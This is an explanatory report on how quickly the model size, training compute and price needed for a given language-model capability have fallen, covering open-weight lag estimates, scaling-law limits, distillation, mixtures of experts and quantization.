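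Mixtures of experts made this possible. The laptop has to read every active weight from memory to produce each token. A dense 70-billion-parameter model requires reading 40 GB per token, which limited the late-2024 version of the laptop to 8 to 12 tokens per second. A dense model twice as large would have run at around the article's minimum speed. DeepSeek V4 Flash has only 13 billion active parameters, so it can fill far more of the memory and still run quickly. The laptop on sale in May 2026 could also read memory about 50% faster than the one on sale in May 2024.

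The series also has smaller faults. It drops from 16 to 14 in March 2025, which can't happen if each entry is the best model available, since the older model could still run. The scores come from full-precision versions in data centres, and the article estimates that compression to 4 bits lowers them by 1 to 3 points, with a slightly larger loss for DeepSeek V4 Flash. That model leads Qwen3.6 27B by only one point, so their order could be reversed on an actual laptop.

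Qwen3.6 27B is the better evidence for shrinkage. It scores 46 and needs only 15 GB. *The LLM Time Machine* compares it with Qwen2.5 72B, the best model for the same laptop in September 2024. Qwen2.5 72B has 2.7 times as many parameters but scored 71% on MMLU-Pro, 15 points lower than Qwen3.6 27B.

Even this comparison starts from a model that was larger than necessary. Qwen2.5 32B came out in the same month and scored 70% on MMLU-Pro in Epoch AI's data. In May 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 scored 74%. The size needed for 70% therefore fell fourfold in just over eight months, halving about every four months. This is close to the densing law's rate, on a test that was not used to derive it. But this is only one pair of models, and only the smaller one reasons at length before answering.

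### Open models of any size

Studies of the largest open-weight models are more recent and more numerous. They are indirectly relevant to home computers because developers of small models can learn from large open ones and train on their outputs.

Epoch AI's figure of a four-month lag for early 2026 depends on a lenient test. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. It then found the latest date on which the best model available was not significantly better. The open model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled benchmark scores. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's actual ECI score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

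The average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models had fallen slightly further behind.

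In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and choose four benchmarks for each. They set the best result in an era to 100, average the four scores, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first important closed model.

- In the early scaling era, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI had made the latter available to developers.
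- In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek R1 matched the first version of o1 after 8.5 months.
- In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. This conclusion rests on three eras whose boundaries, benchmarks and starting models they chose themselves, and the last drop is much less than a halving if GPT-5.2 is the starting point. Frontier developers now also release models more often, every 51 days on average in the current era compared with 213 in the first, so each new model may be a smaller step and easier to match. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

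*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in computer security by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In the institute's own tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them.

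### Why the measured lags differ

Estimates disagree partly because people count in different directions. Raschka starts from an open model's release and looks back to the first closed model with the same score, which puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind when it came out. Cloutier and colleagues start from a closed model and count forward until an open one beats it. By their count, the same release ended a wait of nearly 17 months for an open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B beat it by more than ten points on their scale, so the wait was probably long partly because developers rarely released large open models.

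The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. On the Progress Index, Raschka puts the original DeepSeek R1 at 130 days behind, counting from the day OpenAI released the first version of o1. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12 points short of that model, and DeepSeek needed another four months to close the gap. Public benchmarks may also understate how far behind open models are in general. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that they understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

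The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a shorter lag than Epoch AI's average over every day.

With so much variation between methods, a trend in the lag is hard to establish. In *Prediction*, written in June 2026, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the lag on the Intelligence Index, which projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't trust the result because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's reading for that same date was 93 days. It uses a different index from the same company, but open models had clearly not caught up.

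The narrowing of the gap on security tasks is uncertain for the same reason. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's security index, at the long end of AISI's range for the older GLM-5.2.

### A steady lag and a growing gap

The gap in ability is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed at which the frontier is improving. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top ECI score rose by about 9 points, or 13 a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, almost 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro in under seven months, or about 27 a year. A six-month lag amounts to between 6 and 7 points at the first rate and more than 13 at the second, so the gap could double even if the lag stayed the same. The comparison is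 approximate because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive.

When ability grows exponentially, a constant lag in months produces a widening gap in ability. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla fitted trends to these measurements and put closed models at 8 to 12 hours, doubling every 5.5 months, with open models about 4.4 months behind. If closed models manage 10 hours, that lag puts open models at 5.7 hours. One doubling later, with the same lag, the figures are 20 and 11.5 hours, and the gap has grown from 4.3 hours to 8.5.

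A sudden jump at the frontier also widens the performance gap immediately, while the time lag grows only until an open model reaches the new level. AISI saw such a jump in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better on its security tests than earlier models. It cautioned that its figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later joint test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but remained far behind the leading American models.

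## How fast have the compute and the price of a given capability fallen?

A lag in months doesn't measure compute or price, but other studies track how much compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability, or how much customers pay to use one. The published rates of decline range from about 40% a year to a factor of 900 a year. Much of that range comes from differences in what the studies measure, and only some of the rates are closely related to model size.

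### Three times less training compute a year

The older standard estimate is that the training compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three a year, which means it halves every 7.6 months. This estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula relating the performance of language models from 2012 to 2023 to their size, training data and date.

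Such an estimate is hard to make because developers used more compute over the same years in which their methods improved, and a regression can't easily separate the two effects. The figure also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length, and its data end before the first reasoning models came out in 2024. The figure is therefore more useful as a record of past progress than as an estimate of the current rate.

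### A common scale for old and new models

A newer estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gets round part of this difficulty by comparing models that share a training recipe. Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models several years apart, so the team first put all models on a common scale:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated an ability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Epoch AI uses the same method for the ECI, with different units.

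The next step relates ability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

The constant k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. Models built to one recipe have the same b, so any difference in ability between them comes from compute. Ho and colleagues used this to estimate k for the three families with enough data, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among those at the frontier of ability. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given C falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, and halves every 4.6 months.

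The result depends heavily on k, which differs between the three families:

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly reduction in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

Small differences in k matter so much because k is the divisor in an exponent. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 gives a 4.5-fold reduction and a k of 0.12 gives a 12-fold one. A lower k also means that better methods account for more of the observed progress, which raises the estimate further, to 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1- to 50-fold.

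The estimate also depends on the method. Estimating k from every model with known compute gave a smaller reduction of 2.7 times a year. That is probably too low, because models with more compute also tended to have better methods, which inflates k. A plain regression on compute and release date gave 20 times a year. Six is a reasonable middle value, but it uses a k estimated from twelve models from one company.

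### Catching up with an existing model

As a check, Ho and colleagues also skipped the formula and looked for models that reached an old level of ability with less compute. In each of ten narrow bands of ability, they took the first model and every later one that set a new low for compute. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider the method quite unreliable and put it in an appendix.

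In December 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made the appendix's method his main one. He thought it was better because it draws on more models than the twelve used to find k. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with Intelligence Index scores for models from 2023 to 2025. For every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with the least compute so far. The median reduction in compute across these lines was 16 times a year, a halving time of three months. An average weighted by how much he trusted each line gave 57 times, which he rounded to 60, a halving time of two months.

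Two Alibaba models served as a check. Qwen2.5 72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3 30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and did better on the tests with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one-eleventh as much. If the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, an elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months.

All of these direct comparisons measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what some model has already done. They don't measure progress at the frontier, which is how much the best models would improve through better methods if compute stayed the same. Catching up can be faster because a developer can train on the older model's outputs, may know something about how its makers built it, and knows from the start that the goal is attainable. The older model may also have used compute inefficiently, which would make some of the saving easy.

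The running example is about catching up, so the catch-up rate is the relevant one. It is unclear how much faster that rate is. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis. Including them lowered the estimate from 6 times a year to about 5, though one might expect it to rise.

The direct method is very sensitive to individual models because it uses only the first model to reach a score and the later models that set new lows for compute. If the first model used an unusually large amount of compute, the later reduction looks very large. At 45 points on the Intelligence Index, the MIRI researcher's series began with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Nobody had invented a tenfold better method in that week, but the fitted line for this level implies a reduction of about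 30,000 times a year. Ho and colleagues give a similar warning about GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to about 244 million times in a year.

Errors in the compute figures have the same effect, since a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to be wrongly counted as a record. The MIRI researcher's analysis initially gave a rate of about 200-fold a year, until he corrected the figures for a few models.

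One critic argued that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models widely thought to have made up for weak methods with a great deal of compute. When the researcher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other objections still apply. Newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind or to have seen some of the questions. Reasoning models also need less training compute to reach a given score partly because they use more compute for each answer.

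The researcher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, lower than his weighted average, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. He and the critic each forecast the least compute needed to score 65 on the Intelligence Index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached that score a year earlier with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The researcher expected 1.9 × 10²³, or 20 times less, and the critic expected 3 × 10²³, or about 13 times less. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so current scores don't directly show whether either forecast was right. But the two forecasts are close. The critic agreed that three times a year is too low for catching up, but added that a forecast based on benchmark scores would overstate the real gain.

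### The price of a token

By some measures, the price of a given capability has fallen much faster than the training compute needed to reach it. Epoch AI found that between April 2023 and March 2025, the price per token for equivalent performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that these raw prices also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and extra spending on training that makes models cheaper to run.

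In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall. The price of a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), a rate that halves the price every 16 months. Zhu built a price index of the kind economists use for computers, matching 21,024 posted prices to an ability scale based on benchmark scores, then estimating how price varies with ability and how it changed over time at constant ability.

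One reason for the difference is that Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, while Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model at each level of ability. But in Zhu's data, the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level, so the period and the choice of models must also matter. Among 56 models with usage records for 2025, the price at constant ability fell sevenfold in a year, and more than twentyfold when Zhu gave heavily used models more weight.

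An index that follows each model's own price fell by only 7% a year. Customers got more for their money because new models offered greater ability at similar prices, so the index that accounts for ability fell in steps as new models were added. Half of its total fall came in February and September 2025, when the data first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. Starting the series one month later, after the February step, reduces the yearly fall from 40% to 35%.

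The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. This doesn't prove that the trend has ended, since a market that moves in steps will have flat periods. But a smooth curve can fit badly over periods of less than a year, and Zhu cautions against using the fitted rate to forecast later months. A change of data source can also create a step in the index. An earlier version of the paper reported a faster fall because it included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The median price change was zero among models priced in both July and August.

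The ability scale adds further uncertainty. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in Zhu's scale behaved differently for models from different years, which may mean that some models had seen the questions. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it roughly halved the estimated rate of price decline under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments. A price index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Ho and colleagues' estimates of training compute also depend on these distances, so the same problem could affect them.

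### The price of a finished task

The price per token can fall without making a task cheaper, because models use different numbers of tokens to solve the same problem. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million output tokens and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a newer reasoning model costs $1 per million output tokens but uses 10,000. Both solutions cost one cent, although the price per token has fallen tenfold. On a home computer, the extra tokens mostly add time. At 20 tokens per second, the first solution takes 50 seconds and the second takes more than eight minutes.

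The two Qwen models are a more extreme case. Qwen2.5 72B generated about 8.5 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, and Qwen3 30B-A3B generated about 60 million. At typical prices of $0.40 and $0.60 per million output tokens, the cost rose from about $3.40 to about $36, even though the newer model has fewer than half the parameters. Prices for the same model differ a lot between providers, so the ratio between the two costs is approximate.

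*The Price of Progress* accounts for longer answers by calculating the cost of running a benchmark, which is each model's token prices multiplied by the number of tokens it used. The team collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and regressed the logarithm of this cost on score and date. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. The table gives the yearly fall in cost at a fixed score for the remaining models.

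| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7 times | – | – |

The second column of figures is meant to remove the effect of competition on profit margins. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so providers can't charge much more than it costs to run. The last column also removes the fall in hardware costs, which the paper puts at 30% a year. The paper attributes the remaining fall, a factor of about three a year, to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation.

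The evidence for that figure is fairly thin. Its 90% interval on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8 times. When the team included all open-weight models, not only those with the best combinations of price and score, it found no clear fall in cost on that benchmark after adjusting for hardware. The rate also varies with performance. In the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, the unadjusted cost fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the adjusted figure is close to the rate for pre-training compute. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although the two estimates cover different years and different kinds of efficiency.

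Other estimates show the cost per task falling faster. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. According to Zhu, that estimate, by Emberson and Roodman, tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a rate equivalent to a factor of 64 a year. Its main example is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning programming tasks. Reaching GPT-4's score on WeirdML cost about $0.60 per task with GPT-4 itself and about $0.0014 with Llama 3.3 70B, a fall by a factor of more than 400.

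Zhu also tried to measure the price per task but could not establish whether it had risen or fallen. One series, starting in April 2025, rose by 36% a year. Another, starting in September 2025, more than doubled, and a third, starting in March 2026, fell by 38% a year. The 95% interval for each includes zero change. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold fall. Zhu's revised paper withdraws the first version's per-task result for lack of evidence.

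Meanwhile, according to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by 3 to 18 times a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that training models to reason mainly helps them make use of longer outputs, so the higher running costs will persist. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reasoning training scales. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rising cost per task to longer tasks. It estimates that on the longest tasks frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate, they cost roughly 3% as much as human labour, and that this share hasn't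 increased.

### From compute and price to model size

*The Price of Progress* uses the rule of thumb that the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, because developers who want the most from a training budget increase parameters and data together. Under that rule, a model a tenth of the size takes a hundredth of the compute to train. The table applies the rule to the running example.

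| Yearly reduction in training compute | Implied halving time for size | Time to a tenfold smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (pre-training, 2012 to 2023) | 15 months | 50 months |
| 6 times (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 9 months | 31 months |
| 16 times (median for catching up) | 6 months | 20 months |
| 20 times (the MIRI researcher's overall view) | 5.6 months | 18 months |
| 60 times (weighted average for catching up) | 4 months | 13.5 months |

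Even the fastest of these rates is slower than the densing law's 3.5-month halving time. To match it under the square-root rule, training compute would have to fall by a factor of about 116 a year. Overtraining is a likely explanation for the gap, because it shrinks models without any improvement in methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting the compute per answer tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. A forecaster who relies on the table alone will therefore tend to expect small models to arrive later than they do.

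Mixture-of-experts models cause an error in the opposite direction, because training compute depends on active parameters, not total parameters. From Qwen2.5 72B to Qwen3 30B-A3B, training compute fell 11-fold and active parameters from 72 billion to about 3 billion. Total parameters fell only 2.4-fold, less than the 3.3-fold reduction the square-root rule would have predicted.

Prices are a much poorer guide to size. On WeirdML, the cost of reaching GPT-4's score fell more than 400-fold, while the number of parameters fell 26-fold, from 1.8 trillion to 70 billion. The price per task also depends on answer length, and with the Qwen models it moved in the opposite direction to size. The adjusted price of open-weight models comes closest to a technical measure, but it reflects active parameters and answer length, neither of which determines whether a model fits in memory.

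The price series add little to the running example, and the estimates of training compute provide only a rough check on it. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of 20 in a year, the square-root rule implies that the required model becomes about 4.5 times smaller. Longer training would have to allow a further 2.2-fold reduction in size for a 40-billion-parameter model to match today's 400-billion-parameter models by late 2027.

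## What produced the gains, and can each source keep giving?

A halving time will hold for another year or two only if whatever caused the earlier halvings keeps working. Developers have shrunk models by training them longer, improving the training data, copying larger models, teaching models to reason at length, activating only part of a model for each token, and storing weights in fewer bits. Some of these methods work only once, and others make a model easier to run without reducing its parameter count.

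### Training small models for longer

Overtraining replaces parameters with training data. The limit of this exchange follows from a formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper in which DeepMind introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

As in the densing law's formula, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss on ordinary text rather than on benchmark answers, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. DeepMind fitted the constants to more than 400 models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives them as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

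Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its size term, A/N^α, is therefore 0.0835 and its data term, B/D^β, is 0.1632, which makes about 0.247 together. Another model reaches the same loss if its own two terms also add up to 0.247, and E drops out of the comparison. More data can push the data term towards zero but leaves the size term unchanged. The size term alone must therefore be below 0.247, which means that

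N > (A/0.247)^(1/α) ≈ 2.9 billion.

With the same methods, a model below a certain size could not match Chinchilla, however much data it was trained on. At 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, the data term is 0.084. That leaves 0.163 for the size term, so a model with about 9.8 billion parameters is large enough to match Chinchilla.

The 2022 constants were unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered part of DeepMind's data from the 2022 paper's charts and repeated the fit. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding in the published constants biased the predictions. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, while DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The new constants are A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.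 Unlike the original constants, they agree with the ratio of data to parameters that DeepMind chose for Chinchilla, according to Epoch AI's summary of the replication, *Chinchilla scaling*.

The table gives the model size that each set of constants requires to match Chinchilla's loss.

| Training tokens | Parameters needed (2022 constants) | Parameters needed (2024 constants) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 70 billion |
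| 15 trillion | 9.8 billion | 20 billion |
| 30 trillion | 7.6 billion | 17 billion |
| 100 trillion | 5.6 billion | 14.5 billion |
| Unlimited | 2.9 billion | 10.7 billion |

The first part of the reduction takes relatively little extra compute. Even with the 2024 constants, increasing the training data from 1.4 to 15 trillion tokens makes the model 3.4 times smaller for about three times the training compute. Doubling the data from there to 30 trillion tokens removes only another 15 to 23% of the parameters.

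A similar limit applies at any size. When a developer splits compute between parameters and data to minimize loss, a 1% increase in either lowers the loss by the same amount, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting that equation into the formula shows that overtraining can shrink such a model by a factor of at most (1 + α/β)^(1/α), which is about 10 with the 2022 constants and about 7 with the 2024 ones.

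In the running example, the target has usually been trained on far more data than Chinchilla, so overtraining can shrink it less. Suppose a dense model with 400 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the 2022 constants, a 40-billion-parameter model would need about 650 trillion tokens to match it, over forty times as many. With the 2024 constants, it could never match it, because even with unlimited data a model would need about 85 billion parameters. Overtraining alone therefore can't produce a tenfold reduction from a target like this.

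Better data or a better architecture changes the constants, which moves the whole curve. If an improvement reduced A by a fifth, the parameter floor for a given loss would fall by almost half, because the exponent 1/α is close to 3. Xiao and colleagues explain the densing law this way, suggesting that developers keep raising α through better data, algorithms and architectures, so the same number of parameters gives a lower loss.

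The exact position of the floor is also uncertain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of large models poorly, and that its errors grow as the compute gap widens between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicts. A different formula was more accurate in most of the extrapolation tests in *Skaling* (2026). The steep fall in returns seems more reliable than any exact figure for the floor. Overtraining has already produced much of the gain it can for small models, so further halvings will have to come mainly from changes that move the curve.

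### Better and synthetic data

Developers improve training data by removing duplicates and low-quality pages and by increasing the share of useful material, such as textbooks, code and worked mathematics. The model then learns more from each token, so it needs fewer parameters or less compute to reach a given level of performance.

The size of this gain is hard to measure because the loss depends on the text used to test the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) relies on a large comparison of datasets by other researchers. Those researchers claimed a tenfold gain in training efficiency for their own dataset, but most of the older web datasets they tested were within a factor of three of one another. Under the square-root rule, a threefold saving in compute corresponds to a model about 1.7 times smaller, and a tenfold saving to one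 about 3.2 times smaller. Gundlach and colleagues call the data estimates highly uncertain and note that newer datasets could have a larger effect.

Better data can keep helping, but strict filtering leaves fewer tokens and overtraining needs more, so developers who want very large datasets may have to accept worse text.

Synthetic data, text that a model generates for training, eases this shortage. Erdil compares the method to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which learned from games it played against itself. A developer can use a lot of compute to produce each token, for instance by generating many solutions to a problem and keeping only the correct ones. This puts more compute into training a small model without adding parameters. It should work best for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is less clearly repeatable in subjects where checking millions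 of answers is impractical, and there developers depend more on a larger model to write good answers.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers and train the student on them. A developer with access to the teacher's internals can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than the finished text because they also show which other words were plausible. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both distilled from larger models, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had confirmed it.

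Xiao and colleagues, however, found that most of the compressed models they studied had a lower capability density than the larger models they were made from. Developers had compressed them by distillation, by pruning (deleting the less important parts of a network), or by both. Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-minitron-4B were all less dense than Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-2-2B was less dense than Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The researchers suspected that developers had not trained the compressed models for long enough.

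A distilled student can be less dense than its teacher and still be the best model of its size, so this comparison doesn't show that distillation is useless. It compares each student with its teacher, but a developer who wants a 3-billion-parameter model needs to know whether distillation gives a better one than training from scratch.

Later results have been much better. For example, a small model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 beat Qwen2.5 32B on MMLU-Pro with a quarter of the parameters. Some evidence also supports the suspicion about short training. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, compressed Qwen3-1.7B to about two bits per weight, then trained the compressed model for longer on data that included complete reasoning texts from the original model and from DeepSeek-R1. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 46.7% to 73.0% with no change in its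 size in memory. The original model scored 91.2%. The compressed model had fewer bits than the original but the same number of parameters, so the result is only indirect evidence about ordinary distillation.

Distillation can continue as long as there are better teachers, so progress in small models depends partly on progress in large ones. If developers stopped building larger models, students could still catch up with existing teachers, but the supply of better answers would grow more slowly. The same would happen if the leading laboratories kept their best models private or prevented customers from collecting enough answers to train on. Outsiders already can't access the internals of closed models, so they can use only the cruder kind of distillation.

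This dependence is a small problem for the 12-month version of the running example. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both score higher on the Progress Index than MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, and anyone can download their weights, which laboratories can't withdraw once people have copied them. The problem is larger over two years, because the next tenfold reduction would need even better teachers, and developers haven't yet decided whether to make those available.

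### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers teach models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful approaches more likely. The model can then break a problem into parts, check its work and try again. This lets a small model solve problems it could not solve in one short answer.

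Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Under the square-root rule, a model about a third the size could then perform as well, though its answers would be longer.

Most of this gain will probably be hard to repeat against today's large models, which also reason. When EXAONE 4.0 or Qwen3 30B-A3B beat older models that answered without reasoning first, part of the improvement came from reasoning itself. A small model now gains an advantage from reasoning only if it reasons better or for longer than the large model it is compared with. A halving time estimated by comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning ones is therefore too short for a forecast in which both reason. This doesn't affect the densing law's own estimate, which covers only base models.

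Developers can still run more reinforcement learning on small models, and small models cost less per token, so they can make more attempts for the same money. But Erdil expected larger models to benefit more as the reasoning budget increases. He thought a small model might lose coherence in long texts or miss the complex patterns needed for harder problems. If he is right, small models will keep improving on short problems but will have more trouble matching larger models on long tasks.

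### Mixtures of experts

Gundlach and colleagues estimate, based on earlier studies, that using a mixture of experts reduces training compute by about a factor of two. They treat this factor as constant, so a developer who switches from a dense model gets the gain once.

The design reduces the number of parameters used on each token, to about 5% of the total in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and 3% in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it doesn't reduce total parameters. It therefore does little to support a claim about models with 40 billion total parameters, since a model of that size would usually perform better, though more slowly, if it used all its parameters on every token.

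In the running example, mixtures of experts matter mainly because they make the target easier to match. Developers have already moved most of their large models to this design, so that switch is no reason to expect another tenfold reduction after 2027. Developers may still find better ways to choose the number and size of the experts, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such improvements could help larger models more.

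### Fewer bits per weight

Bonsai 27B, which PrismML made from Qwen3.6 27B, is an extreme case of quantization. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a ternary version, in which each weight is −1, 0 or +1, and a 1-bit version, in which each weight is −1 or +1. In both, every group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit number that sets their scale, which adds 16/128, or 0.125, bits per weight. A ternary weight takes log₂(3), or about 1.585, bits, so the total is about 1.71 bits per weight for the ternary version and 1.125 for the 1-bit version.

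PrismML tested both on 15 benchmarks. The table also includes ordinary compressed versions of the same model, with figures from *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, PrismML's download page for the ternary version.

| Version of Qwen3.6 27B | Actual bits per weight | Size of weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 54 GB | 85.1 |
| Ordinary "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 85.0 |
| Ordinary "2-bit" | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.7 |
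| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 GB | 80.5 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.1 |

The 5.9 GB is a theoretical size. Current software stores each ternary weight in two bits, so the file takes about 7.2 GB. An app on an iPhone with 12 GB of memory can use about 6 GB, so only the 1-bit version fits.

PrismML describes these results as keeping 95% and 90% of the original's performance. The decline looks worse when measured by mistakes, as the average share of lost points rises from 15% to 19.5% for the ternary version and to 24% for the 1-bit version. The losses also vary by task, with the 1-bit version falling by less than 4 points in mathematics, from 95.3 to 91.7, but by 14 in the use of software tools, from 80 to 66.

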